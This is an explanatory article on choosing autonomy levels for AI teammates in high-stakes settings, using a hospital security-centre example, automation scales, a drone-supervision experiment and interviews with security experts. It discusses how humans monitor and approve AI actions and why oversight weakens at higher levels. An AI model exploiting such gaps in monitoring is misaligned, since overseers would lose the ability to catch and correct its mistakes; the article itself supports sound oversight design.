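# Setting autonomy levels for AI teammates from human trust and perception in high-stakes work

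## Autonomy levels, trust and situational awareness

An AI teammate is an AI agent with its own role in a team, whose work the other members depend on. Researchers have studied such agents in hospitals, aviation, emergency response and military units. An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do on a given task without human input. The level can differ between tasks, so an agent might be allowed to sort incoming email but not delete any. Designers choose the level based partly on the agent's record and partly on what the people around it report, including how far they trust it, whether they can follow what it is doing, how often they think it fails and how much damage they expect from a mistake. The underlying research comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and much of it is older than present-day AI. Most of the direct evidence about AI teammates comes from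 interviews, written scenarios and small experiments.

### One decision at five levels

Suppose an AI agent works in a hospital's security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors its systems for attacks and responds to them. At three in the morning, the agent flags a ward workstation that is sending data to an address it has never contacted, in a pattern that fits malware. The agent could disconnect the workstation from the network to stop any infection from spreading, but the nurses would lose the screen on which they read prescriptions.

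The case is invented, but the action is fairly ordinary. Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Autonomy*, list automated isolation among the ways AI tools can respond to an attack. They interviewed 27 security experts and explained to them a five-level scale, from AI as a decision aid to AI that has no interaction with a human. On a scale like this, the night goes as follows.

At the lowest level, *decision support*, the agent shows the analyst on shift what it has found and may recommend isolating the workstation. The analyst makes the decision and carries it out. Under *human approval*, the agent prepares the isolation but carries it out only if the analyst approves, so the workstation stays online if nobody responds. Under *human veto*, the agent announces that it will isolate the workstation in, say, five minutes, and does so unless the analyst stops it. Under *execute and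 inform*, the agent isolates the workstation immediately and then tells the analyst, who can reconnect it. A *fully automated* agent isolates the workstation without telling the analyst, who may learn of it only when the ward calls to report the problem.

Human approval and human veto differ in practice largely in what happens when the human does nothing. If an analyst is busy with another alert, a possible infection keeps running under human approval, whereas under human veto the AI isolates the computer without the analyst having read about it. Which is worse depends on the computer. Isolating one in the billing office loses somebody an hour's work, while isolating the only screen on a ward just before the medication round could hurt a patient. The contextual risk of an action is the harm it would do in a particular setting if it were wrong, given how far the harm spreads, whether anyone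 can reverse it, and when it happens.

### Where the levels come from

The idea of graded autonomy comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people steer the arms and sensors of remote submersibles. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed levels of automation because people at the time commonly spoke of a system as either automated or not. Their scale has ten steps. At step one the human does everything. At steps two to four the computer offers a full set of options, then a narrower set, then a single suggestion. At step five it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at step six it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at step seven it acts first and informs the human afterwards. Over the last three steps it informs the human less and less, until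 at step ten it acts and ignores the human. Critics complained that the scale didn't help designers choose a step, but according to the textbook it was never meant to.

A single autonomy level for a whole system was also too coarse. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The hospital's agent might collect network logs and match them against known attacks with no human involved, but still need a person's approval before it disconnects anything. Parasuraman and colleagues were generally comfortable with high automation in the first two stages, but wanted lower levels for decisions and actions where a mistake would be grave.

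Recent design work for uncrewed naval vessels reached a similar conclusion. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) takes an eight-level scale from NASA and names each level, such as "task delegation" for level 4 and "goal delegation" for level 6. It uses the scale to write team design patterns, reusable templates that set out who in a team of people and machines does what. Two naval experts tried two of these patterns in a scenario that ran from a quiet patrol to an acute threat. In the pattern built on level 4, the system proposes tasks and the human picks. In the one built on level 6, the system generates tasks and executes the best one, and the human can intervene only once execution has begun. The experts had no overall favourite and found that each level suited some situations.

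So the designers mixed them in a third pattern. The vessels gather and filter information on their own and offer a first interpretation with reasons, while the operator can still call up the unfiltered data. The system also ranks possible actions, and the operator can overrule the ranking. The vessels carry out routine manoeuvres, such as avoiding each other, automatically, but wait for a human before doing anything safety-critical or escalatory. Two further experts preferred this arrangement, but four experts in all is a very small sample, and van Tuijn and colleagues say they have not fully evaluated their claims for the mixed pattern. They also list likely drawbacks, including that an operator may lose track of which mode is on and who is in control.

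In their design, "human-approved execution" runs an action after explicit approval or when a visible countdown expires. The second route is easy to miss, and it counts as human veto on the five-level scale because the action runs unless someone stops it. If a hospital bought such a system believing that nothing would happen without a click, it would be wrong about its own security.

### Trust, reliance and awareness

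Two definitions of trust are common in this research. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define it as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, define it as the willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects things to go well, which is closer to a decision. The second definition is more useful for setting autonomy levels, since raising a level means accepting more vulnerability. Trust here means a person's willingness to depend on the agent when something is at stake. For example, an analyst trusts the agent in this sense if she would let it isolate ward machines during her meal break.

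Reliance is what a person does with the agent's output or actions. An analyst who approves every request within two seconds relies on the agent heavily, even if she reports little trust in it on a questionnaire. Trust does affect reliance, and Lee and See argue that it does so most when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review for the US military of gaps in research on such teams, names other influences, including self-confidence, workload and the demands of the task. With forty alerts open, an analyst may approve an isolation she has doubts about because she has no time to check it. Reliance can also depend less on trust for a better reason, such as the agent explaining its request. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which a route planner asked people to let it redirect a drone. When it showed them why,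 compliance doubled and was no longer correlated with trust.

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in an agent and the agent's reliability on a given task. Suppose the agent is nearly always right about phishing emails but wrong about infected machines three times in ten. A well-calibrated analyst accepts its verdicts on emails and checks its verdicts on machines. Poor calibration leads to what Lee and See call misuse, relying on automation where it is too unreliable, or disuse, rejecting automation that would have helped.

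The National Academies committee warns against treating calibration as the whole goal. Studies conflict on whether better calibration improves how well the person and agent perform together. One possible explanation is that if the analyst and the agent go wrong on the same cases, knowing when to doubt the agent helps her little, because her own judgement is bad there too. The committee also points out that it can be sensible to rely on an agent that does a task worse than a person would, if this frees the person for something more important.

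To calibrate trust during a shift, people need to know what is going on. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley divides situational awareness into perceiving, understanding and foreseeing. For example, an analyst perceives that the ward workstation has gone offline, understands that the agent isolated it because of suspicious traffic, and foresees that the nurses will have no prescriptions on screen at the six o'clock round, so she rings the ward. An analyst can perceive a change without understanding it or foreseeing its effects, and a dashboard full of green and red lights may show her only the change. Endsley and David Kaber studied the middle levels of automation in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), partly because people who still have a part in the work may stay more aware of what is happening.

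### Tool or teammate

Lyons and colleagues use the example of a pilot to explain the difference between a tool and a teammate. The pilot trusts the autopilot with his life and gives it no more thought than the buttons in a lift. The same pilot would probably recoil if asked to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone instead of a human wingman, although both machines make decisions that keep him alive. The autopilot does one predictable thing that he can easily check, but he has to wonder whether the drone will help when he needs it and whether it sees the same threats he does.

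On this account, an agent becomes a teammate when it has its own role, communicates its intentions to the others, and does work so interdependent with theirs that neither side can finish alone. Autonomy alone is not enough. A warehouse cart that plans its own routes around people may be highly autonomous, but it is not a teammate. The hospital's agent qualifies if the analyst plans her night around what it handles and it keeps her informed.

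Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 experimental and field studies of people working with AI, and say that people should come to see AI as a "genuine teammate" if collaboration is to improve. One objection is that the word invites trust the agent has not earned. When a human colleague says "leave that one to me", the listener knows from long experience that colleagues usually want what the team wants and feel bad when they let it down. That experience is not evidence about a piece of software. Lyons and colleagues count it as an advantage of teaming that it calls up social habits which evolved for hunting and warfare in groups. Those habits may well make cooperation smoother, but they would do so equally with an agent that is wrong three times in ten.

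The National Academies committee raises a similar concern when it says that any assumption of shared goals in a team deserves examination. An agent that isolates machines to protect the network shares a goal with the nurses until it cuts off a computer they are using. "Teammate" is still a useful word for the real dependence between people and agent, which a designer has to plan for, but calling an agent a teammate doesn't establish whether it is any good.

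### What higher autonomy costs

A higher autonomy level saves time. An agent that isolates a machine at once may stop an infection that would have spread while an analyst read the alert. But people become less able to notice and correct the agent's mistakes. The classic account of this problem is a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about process plants and flight decks.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

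Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without use, and a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for this and must act on very little information. The machine hands over control when something unusual has happened, which is also when the job requires more skill than average.

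Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody must notice when the alarm breaks. They can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem arises if the company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than the operator. She then cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

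Bainbridge supported automation in some situations. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she thought the machine should shut down automatically. Isolating a spare office computer is close to the second case, but isolating the ward workstation is not.

Bainbridge's argument about chemical plants applies less well to a security team while its analysts handle their own alerts. Their screens are rarely quiet, and Bainbridge observed that operators who deal with alarms all day stay in practice. Once an agent takes the easy alerts, though, analysts are left with the hard ones and have fewer chances to learn what a normal alert looks like.

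### An experiment with four levels

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) measured the effects of changing only the autonomy level. Each participant supervised four simulated drones searching a desert town for soldiers. The team had to label every target as friendly, enemy or neutral, and after each five-minute mission the participant chose a safe route for a convoy. Everyone flew four missions, one at each level, in varying order. Forty-nine people finished, and the researchers analysed data from 41, whose average age was 24. More than half had never used a drone.

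In all four conditions the drones flew themselves and photographed the targets they found, but the conditions differed in who labelled them. Under "manual", the participant labelled each target unaided. Under "advice", a message showed the drone's suggested label and the participant then chose one from a menu. Under "consent", the drone's label was already selected in the menu and the participant confirmed or changed it. Under "veto", the drone labelled the target and filed it as solved, and the participant could open the file and correct it. The name "veto" is misleading because the participant could only correct the label after the drone had acted. The condition therefore corresponds to execute and inform, and the experiment had no condition with a countdown. The drones missed two targets in every mission and got two labels wrong whenever they did the labelling. This made them about 92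 per cent reliable at both finding and labelling targets, and the researchers had told participants to expect roughly 90.

| Condition | Corresponding level | Targets correct | Distress score | Workload score | Wrong routes (of 41) | Rated effectiveness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | none | 84.3% | 10.1 | 61.2 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Advice | decision support | 85.0% | 10.6 | 60.8 | 0 | 3.3 |
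| Consent | human approval | 89.1% | 7.4 | 54.0 | 1 | 4.1 |
| Veto | execute and inform | 88.5% | 8.0 | 52.6 | 2 | 3.7 |

Between neighbouring conditions, only the step from advice to consent made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, distress and workload. This is surprising because the step was so small. In both conditions the drones were equally accurate, and participants saw the same opinion and had to confirm every label. Apart from the wording, the only difference was that the menu came filled in under consent. Participants said that under advice they still had to do the whole task, and some began to second-guess themselves after a bad suggestion. The researchers suspect the wording also contributed, since under advice a drone "thinks" a target is an enemy and under consent it has "marked" it as one.

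The averages hardly changed between consent and veto, but the handling of errors did. Participants left the largest share of wrong labels uncorrected under veto, and they found fewer of the targets the drones had missed than they did even under manual control. These results fit Bainbridge's argument, but they are suggestive at best, because each mission had only two errors of each kind and Rebensky and colleagues report no significance test for these counts. If anything, the set-up favoured veto, because five minutes is far too short for the loss of attention that Bainbridge describes, while a night shift is long enough for it to occur.

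How much two neighbouring levels differ therefore depends on the measure. Accuracy and workload change substantially at one step in the middle of this scale and hardly at all after it, but a designer concerned about uncorrected mistakes would worry most about the last step.

### Why designers ask people, and what the answers measure

People who do the work know things that logs don't record. A nurse knows whether there is a second screen down the corridor, and an analyst knows how many approval requests she can read properly in an hour before she starts clicking through them. The security experts whom Roch and colleagues interviewed weighed their trust in a tool against the type of task, the benefits and the risks. Much of this knowledge is hard to get without asking.

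Staff's willingness to accept an autonomy level also decides whether it stays in use. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. In the drone experiment, some participants disliked the veto condition because the drone made choices before they could confirm them. An agent that staff resent or work around will not deliver the time savings that justified its autonomy.

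Stated trust reflects a person's attitude toward an agent, not how safe the agent is. Safety depends partly on the agent's failure rate, the share of its actions of one kind that are wrong, measured on cases like those it will meet. It also depends on the catch rate, the share of those wrong actions that a human reviewer notices and stops. People can badly misjudge these rates and think a system is safer than it is. Rebensky and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust after every mission, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the four autonomy levels. Most participants also said that the veto condition helped them scan and monitor the drones, which gave them more time to catch wrong labels, but they corrected the fewest wrong labels in that condition.

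## How to collect the judgements of people who do the work

### Splitting the job into tasks and phases

The first step is to split the job into tasks and ask the hospital's analysts how far they trust the agent with each one, on a scale from one to five. A single rating for the whole job can't set an autonomy level. An analyst who would give the agent five for phishing emails and one for ward workstations may well answer three, which is wrong for both.

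Hauptman (2025), in *A Human-AI Teaming Approach to Closing the Talent Gap in Critical Infrastructure*, compares this to writing the job description for a human hire. The organisation lists the tasks the agent will do and decides how independently it may do them. Hauptman is a US Army cyber officer, and her research is some of the most direct evidence on how to set autonomy levels. She offers her procedure to start a conversation and gives no examples of organisations that have followed it.

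SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), written for designers with no training in human factors, also starts from the tasks. Designers describe the existing work, divide it between person and machine, and look for risks in the division. They use hierarchical task analysis, which means breaking a goal into tasks and those tasks into smaller steps until the steps are concrete enough to argue about. The hospital's goal of stopping an infection might break down into noticing odd network traffic, checking whether the machine is infected, disconnecting it, telling the ward, cleaning the machine and reconnecting it.

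The right autonomy level can depend on the phase of the work as well as the task. EC-Council's *Incident Response in the Age of AI*, from a company that trains and certifies security staff, lists the usual phases of responding to an attack as preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. Blocking a suspicious internet address may be urgent during containment, when an attack is under way, but as a precaution on a quiet day it can wait until somebody has read the request. Kargarnovin and colleagues conclude from their review that people and AI work together best when people can adjust the AI's autonomy from one phase to the next.

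Software development offers the largest set of answers by task. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) analysed what 448 Microsoft developers wrote about where they did and did not want AI in their work, and placed 1,535 answers on a five-level scale that starts at no AI. The median answer was human approval, and 26 per cent of answers let the AI go ahead without it. For design and planning, and for work with people such as mentoring, the median dropped to decision support. Compared with writing code, the odds of accepting a higher level were about a third as large for work with people and about two-thirds higher for testing, review and security work.

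Even those categories were too coarse. Within the testing and security group, developers were happy to let AI generate tests and run security scans but wanted to approve code reviews themselves. A workable rule is to keep splitting a task as long as the people who do it answer "it depends". If an analyst says that disconnecting a machine depends on whether it is on a ward, the hospital should treat the two cases as separate tasks and ask about each. It can stop splitting when the remaining differences wouldn't change anyone's answer.

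### Vignettes

Once designers have a list of tasks, they can ask workers about them using written vignettes, which are short invented scenarios that end in a question. For example, designers could write, "At 3 a.m. the agent finds a billing-office workstation sending data to an unknown address. It was right about nine of the last ten machines it flagged. How much should it do without asking you?"

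In a factorial survey, researchers write several versions of the scenario and vary chosen details between them. They could move the workstation to a ward, change the agent's record to six out of ten, or change the time to midday. Three details with two values each make eight versions. Each ward version matches a billing-office version in every other detail, so the researchers can work out how much the location alone shifts the answers. Asking people directly how much a detail matters to them is less reliable, because they often don't know.

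*Adapt and Overcome*, which Hauptman and three colleagues published in 2023, is the main vignette study of autonomy levels for AI teammates. They recruited 103 participants for a factorial survey with ten vignettes about an AI teammate's autonomy while a team responds to a security incident. They then interviewed 22 of the participants about how an agent that changes its own autonomy level would affect the team's performance and cohesion.

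The researchers concluded that designers can use a team's work cycle, the sequence of phases it goes through, to assign the agent's autonomy level. The level depends on how formal the procedures are in each phase and how predictable the tasks are. When a team follows a set procedure and knows what is coming, designers can choose the level in advance and let it change automatically with the phase. People need to keep more oversight when the team has to improvise. Participants also wanted the agent to adapt in a human-like way. Hauptman reports that incident responders suggested in interviews that an AI teammate could pick out the traces an attacker leaves and feed them directly into the system that blocks hostile traffic.

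In the hospital, matching network logs against a list of known hostile addresses is formal and predictable, so a preset level suits it. Choosing which machines to disconnect while an infection spreads is neither, because the right choice depends on what each ward is doing at that hour. A predictable step can still be unsafe. For example, a recovery checklist might include wiping an infected server, which is irreversible. The finding helps a designer decide whether a level can be fixed beforehand, but how high to fix it also depends on the contextual risk.

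*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review of the field, criticises the study for its hypothetical and abstract scenarios, which may have affected the answers. This problem is typical of vignettes. Someone reading one at a desk has no other alerts open and no ward on the phone, and sees only the details that the researcher thought to include. If nobody on the research team knows that nurses read prescriptions on that screen, the vignette won't mention it, and the answers will be precise but wrong. However, once a vignette has been written and piloted, a hundred people can respond in the time it takes to arrange a few workplace visits. Vignettes are best for measuring how much a detail matters after another method has shown that it might.

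### Contextual inquiry and role coupling

Contextual inquiry is one way to find those details. A researcher watches someone do their job at their workplace and asks questions as they work, such as "Why did you ring the ward before you touched that machine?" The researcher also says aloud what they think is going on, so that the worker can correct them. This brings out habits that people no longer notice and so would not mention in an interview, such as the analyst's private list of machines she never disconnects before eight in the morning.

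In 2024 Hauptman and her colleagues reported twelve contextual inquiries with professionals in two kinds of team, probably security and medical, since Hauptman links a companion paper from the same year to those fields. They asked how human teammates' perceptions could determine the best autonomy level for an agent. They proposed adaptive autonomy, in which the agent's level changes during the work, as a remedy for the loss of oversight that Bainbridge described. The people around the agent would help decide when the level changes, because they can say whether they would notice a mistake, whether they could still do anything about it, and how much harm it would have done by then.

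The most useful idea from this fieldwork is role coupling, meaning how closely a person's task and the agent's depend on each other. Hauptman's doctoral research at Clemson University comprised four studies of adaptive autonomy. She concluded from the contextual inquiries that role coupling plays a significant part in avoiding risk and in defining when an agent needs to change its autonomy level.

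Two of the hospital agent's tasks show why this could be so. When the agent sorts old alerts for a monthly report, nobody else's work depends on the result, and an error can go uncorrected for a week without harm. When it disconnects a ward workstation, the nurse's medication round stops. The agent also depends on the nurse if it needs her to confirm that the workstation is free. Setting an autonomy level for the second task is therefore partly a decision about the work of a nurse who has never logged in to the security system.

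Close coupling spreads harm quickly, but it can also make a mistake easy to spot, so it doesn't always call for a lower autonomy level. The nurse will notice within seconds if her screen goes dark, whereas an error in the monthly report may never be found. Noticing the mistake helps if she can undo it in time. If the ward has a second screen, or a number she can ring at night to get the machine back, the agent might safely do more. A researcher on the ward can check for both.

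The main difficulty is access. A hospital has to let an outsider watch staff who handle patients' records, and each visit takes hours of the researcher's time and some of the worker's. From twelve visits, a researcher can learn that a kind of dependence exists but not how common it is. The typical mistake is to treat the day of the visit as representative. Serious attacks are rare, so the researcher will probably watch a quiet shift and hear about the bad shifts second-hand. And if the agent hasn't been deployed yet, the researcher can only see how the team works without it.

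### Interviews and open questions

Interviews can cover rare events that a visit misses. The interviewer works from a list of questions but follows up on the answers, and learns most by asking about particular cases. "Tell me about the last time someone disconnected the wrong machine" gets more than "How do you feel about automation?" Interviews yield reasons and conditions, such as an analyst who would let the agent act alone at night if it called the ward first. Roch and colleagues conducted 27 security interviews of this kind. The work is mostly in transcribing and sorting the answers afterwards. People often tidy up their memories and describe what they ought to do. For example, an analyst may say, and even believe, that she reads every approval request when she does not.

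Researchers can gather reasons from far more people with written open questions. Choudhuri and colleagues asked developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in a kind of work, and which parts they did not want it to handle and why. Together, the two answers indicated the highest level of autonomy the person would tolerate for that task. Three language models sorted the answers into levels by fixed rules and majority vote. Two researchers re-coded a sample by hand, and their codes closely matched the models'.

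Many people write nothing useful in response to open questions. After removing incomplete and careless responses, Choudhuri and colleagues had 860 people left and dropped 412 of them, nearly half, because their open answers were empty or amounted to "n/a". The first question asked about the next one to three years, so some developers were probably describing tools they hoped to get. Someone who wants AI to take over testing by 2028 hasn't agreed to let today's agent do it unsupervised. A hospital that borrows the method should ask about the agent it plans to install.

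It is useful to collect people's reasons along with the autonomy level they choose, because some reasons have little to do with safety. Developers who identified strongly with a task were less willing to let AI make the decisions in it, and one explained that he enjoyed coding and its challenges. Those who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. People were more willing to hand over decisions in tasks they found demanding. An employer can legitimately care about all of these reasons, but a designer who saw only the chosen level could easily mistake "I like doing this" for "the agent is bad at this". It is more dangerous to treat a request for high autonomy as evidence that the agent can handle the work, since an exhausted analyst may ask for it because she wants fewer alerts.

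### Repeated expert surveys

Interviews give a designer many opinions but no obvious way to combine them. The Delphi method addresses this by surveying the same panel of experts several times. The experts answer separately, and after each round a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. The experts can then revise or defend their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much or reach a level of agreement chosen at the start. Researchers have used the method to ask intensive-care clinicians and data scientists about autonomy levels.

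Suppose that six of ten panellists want human approval before the agent disconnects a ward machine, and four would let it act and then inform them. One of the four writes that every ward keeps printed medication charts for this situation. In the next round, three of the six change their minds. If the panel had voted by a show of hands in a meeting, the charts might not have come up, particularly if the head of security had spoken first.

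The method yields a group answer and a measure of how much the group agrees. It takes weeks or months, mostly spent waiting for replies, and busy experts drop out between rounds. The typical error is to treat agreement as accuracy. Panellists may move towards the majority simply because it is the majority, and ten people who have never seen the agent fail can agree on how often it will fail and still be wrong. It helps to keep the first-round answers and the reasons given by panellists who didn't change theirs, since a dissenter may know something the others don't. For example, the one nurse on a panel of security managers may be outvoted every time about a ward that only she has worked on.

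### Whom to ask

Whichever method the hospital uses, the result depends heavily on who answers. In Choudhuri and colleagues' statistical model, the kind of work, the developers' feelings about each task and their measured traits together explained about 7 per cent of the variation in accepted autonomy. Adding a term for the individual developer raised this to 49 per cent, so people differed in consistent ways that the survey's other questions mostly did not measure. Developers with more experience of AI tools and those more comfortable with risk accepted higher levels of autonomy, but years spent building software made no significant difference.

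A small panel could therefore pick a level that reflects its members more than the task. If the hospital asks only the three analysts who volunteered to try the agent, it will probably hear from enthusiasts. It should ask whoever works the shift in question, as well as people whose tasks are linked to the agent's, in this case nurses. It should also look at the spread of answers before averaging them. If half the analysts want decision support and half want full automation, averaging gives human veto, which nobody asked for, and the hospital should find out why the analysts disagree.

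### Questions for one task

The following set covers one task, disconnecting a ward workstation during containment on a night shift. It is written for an analyst and would suit an interview or a workplace visit.

1. Tell me about the last time someone disconnected a ward machine. What did you know at that moment, and what did you find out later?
2. If the agent wanted to disconnect one tonight, what would you check before agreeing, and how long would it take?
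3. Of the next 100 ward machines it wants to disconnect, how many do you think will turn out to be healthy?
4. If it disconnected a healthy one, who would notice first? How soon, and what would happen to patients in the meantime?
5. Whose work stops when the machine goes offline, and what do they need to hear from you beforehand?
6. What would you have to see on your screen to know what the agent had done, why, and what was likely to happen next?
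7. If you were busy and didn't answer the agent's request, should it wait or go ahead? After how many minutes would your answer change?
8. What is the most it should do here without asking you, and what should it never do?
9. What would have to happen for you to allow it more, or less?

The third question asks for a count because, unlike "I trust it quite a lot", a count can later be compared with the agent's measured failure rate. The seventh distinguishes human approval from human veto without using either term. The question about the autonomy level comes near the end because people tend to defend a level once they have named it. A nurse needs a different version, starting with what she would do if the screen went dark ten minutes before the medication round.

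### Asking again after people have used the agent

The main objection to collecting these judgements is that most respondents are judging an agent they have never used. They may be picturing a film robot or the chatbot on their phone. *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors* (2018) describes an experiment in which some teams believed that their pilot was a synthetic agent. This belief alone made it harder for them to plan and to anticipate what their teammates needed. The paper concludes that people need experience of working with such an agent to overcome negative perceptions. If so, an autonomy level based only on first impressions may be too low. It could also be too high if staff have seen a polished demonstration.

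The obvious remedy is to let people work with the agent and then ask them the same questions again. Hauptman held design sessions with twelve people who had already worked with an AI teammate in the experiment reported in *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (2024). If the agent doesn't exist yet, a person can secretly play its part. For *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?*, researchers had 46 all-human teams complete a simulated task, told some of them that their teammates were autonomous agents, and interviewed everyone afterwards. This gives people a feel for the teamwork, but the hidden human makes human mistakes, so answers about the agent's reliability will still be guesses.

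Once the agent exists, the hospital can run it in "shadow mode", a term from *Autonomous Red vs Blue Teaming* by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff. ISACA recommends measuring the gap between what the AI suggests and what the supervising analyst decides. For the ward workstation, the safest version is for the agent to record that it would have disconnected the machine, and for the analyst to decide without seeing that record. At the end of the month, she can review the cases where she and the agent differed and answer the questions again.

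A month may not be long enough for every analyst to see the agent make a mistake. Suppose the agent would disconnect 40 machines in that time, is wrong about 5 per cent of them, and the cases are spread evenly over four analysts. Each analyst sees ten cases, and the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. So most of the analysts will probably have seen no mistakes, and their trust will go up. The hospital can correct for this by showing every analyst the mistakes from everyone's shifts before it asks them again.

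More favourable answers after use are therefore ambiguous. The developers with more AI experience accepted more autonomy, but Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed them only once. We can't tell from their data whether experience taught people what the tools do well or made them careless, or whether people who already liked AI had used it more. Kargarnovin and colleagues call for studies that follow teams in their workplaces over time, which could separate these explanations. Until then, a hospital can at least record the date and the version of the agent each person had used alongside their answers, and ask again when the agent changes.

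## The levels security experts choose and their reasons

Roch and colleagues asked security experts which of the five autonomy levels would suit each task in their own jobs, and the answers covered the whole scale. The experts wanted AI to offer suggestions at most when assessing a company's risks, but were mostly willing to let it hand out user privileges without telling them. Their reasons are more useful to a designer than the levels, because another organisation can apply the reasons to tasks that nobody in the study mentioned.

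### The interviews

The researchers interviewed 27 people from 23 organisations, mostly in Switzerland, between November 2023 and January 2024. Each expert first described the job without thinking about AI. The interviewer then explained the five levels, and the expert said how much AI should do in each task. The last part of the interview was about trust.

Roch and colleagues analysed the transcripts using grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from what people say instead of testing an existing one. They labelled the first five interviews line by line, grouped the labels into themes and mapped how the themes affected each other. Several experts could describe their reasoning step by step, and the resulting framework follows those descriptions.

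Twenty-five of the 27 experts were managers, with titles such as chief information security officer. Managers answer for a wrongly isolated machine, but they usually don't handle the approval requests that come in at night. Only one of the organisations provided health services. For most of their daily tasks, the experts were imagining what AI might do rather than describing tools they had used. The study was qualitative, so we can't use it to estimate what share of experts would choose each level.

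### From the task to the level

In the framework, the task and the expert's trust in the AI shape how the expert sees the risks and benefits of each autonomy level. The expert then chooses a level by weighing the risks against the benefits.

The experts would give AI more autonomy on urgent tasks and on tasks that suit it better than a person. They thought AI was good at finding patterns in large volumes of data. They wanted people to handle work that depends on knowing the organisation, such as deciding which risks it can accept, and work that requires tact, such as talking to customers in a crisis.

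The experts' trust depended on whether a human could oversee the AI, their own experience with it, and whether they could see how it reached a result. Seven experts said they did not trust AI, and many of the others set conditions on their trust. One expert had tested an AI tool at work and lost interest in using AI for security after the test went badly.

The risks are that the AI makes a mistake, that the damage reaches beyond a single workstation, and that nobody can undo it. The main benefit to the organisation of using AI instead of a person is speed, and the AI can also work all night.

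In the ward workstation example, the task is urgent and analysing network traffic suits AI. But the agent is wrong about infected machines three times in ten, and a mistake would leave the nurses without their screen. The framework includes no weights for these factors, so two people could agree on all the facts and still choose different levels. It works better as a list of things to ask about than as a way to calculate an answer.

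Roch and colleagues also leave people's confidence in their own abilities off the list, because they expect security experts always to have plenty of it. A similar framework for shared workspaces includes it. A security chief with 15 years' experience may have that confidence, but a junior analyst alone on a night shift is less likely to.

### Which tasks went where

| Level | Kind of task | Examples |
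|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Needs creativity, personal responsibility or knowledge of the organisation | Drafting policy, assessing risks |
| Human approval | Suits AI and can wait, but a mistake could have wide effects | Patching software, isolating infected machines |
| Human veto | Has far-reaching effects that are hard to reverse | Managing storage |
| Execute and inform | Urgent, with effects that people can reverse or limit | Configuring firewalls, running automated break-in tests |
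| Fully automated | Routine, with little at stake | Managing user privileges, continuous security monitoring |

The experts found human veto hard to understand or to apply to their tasks, and storage management is the only example of it that Roch and colleagues list. The definition may be part of the reason. In the scale behind the interviews, the system at this level picks an option and executes it, and the operator "can correct and veto". The definition doesn't mention a countdown, so this level is difficult to tell apart from execute and inform.

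Irreversible actions also seem out of place at this level, since under human veto they go ahead if nobody is watching. Taken literally, the table gives less protection against deleting an archive than against disconnecting a laptop. But the experts said they wanted *at least* to be able to veto irreversible actions, which sounds more like a minimum than a preference. A hospital shouldn't take this row as a recommendation to let such actions go ahead automatically when a timer runs out.

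The other puzzling choice is isolating machines, which the experts placed under human approval, among tasks that can wait, although stopping an attack from spreading is among the most urgent security tasks. They may have been thinking of the clean-up, since an appendix to the study describes the task as isolating infected machines "after incidents". The task may also be too broad to have one right level, since it covers both a spare laptop and the server that runs the pharmacy. Roch and colleagues report that the experts found automatic responses very desirable but that many were unsure how much autonomy to allow.

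It may help to separate choosing a response from carrying it out. Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that machines are much better suited to carrying out a response than to choosing one (*Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*).

The top two levels also overlap. The study's main text lists continuous security monitoring as fully automated, but its appendix lists monitoring network traffic under "execute and inform". This matters less than it seems to, because the experts didn't want a message about every routine action, since there would be too many, but presumably they would still want to hear about an attack.

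### Time pressure and reversibility

The experts were willing to allow more autonomy for two reasons, even when a lot was at stake. The first was time pressure. One security architect pointed out that ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment, sometimes breaks out less than an hour after the first infection. An agent that waits for a busy analyst could easily lose most of that hour. The architect argued for speed even though he said he had "relatively little trust in systems that act autonomously".

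The experts also considered whether anyone could undo the AI's action. If an attack would be expensive and the response was reversible, they preferred the AI to act too quickly and have someone undo it later. This makes sense when wrongly isolating a computer, such as one in the billing office, does far less harm than missing an infection.

Time pressure is a weak argument for autonomy when an action can't be undone. Wiping a server removes an infection quickly, but an agent may wipe the wrong server before anyone can object. The experts were therefore more reluctant to allow autonomy when the result was permanent. They were also reluctant to allow high autonomy in medicine and critical infrastructure.

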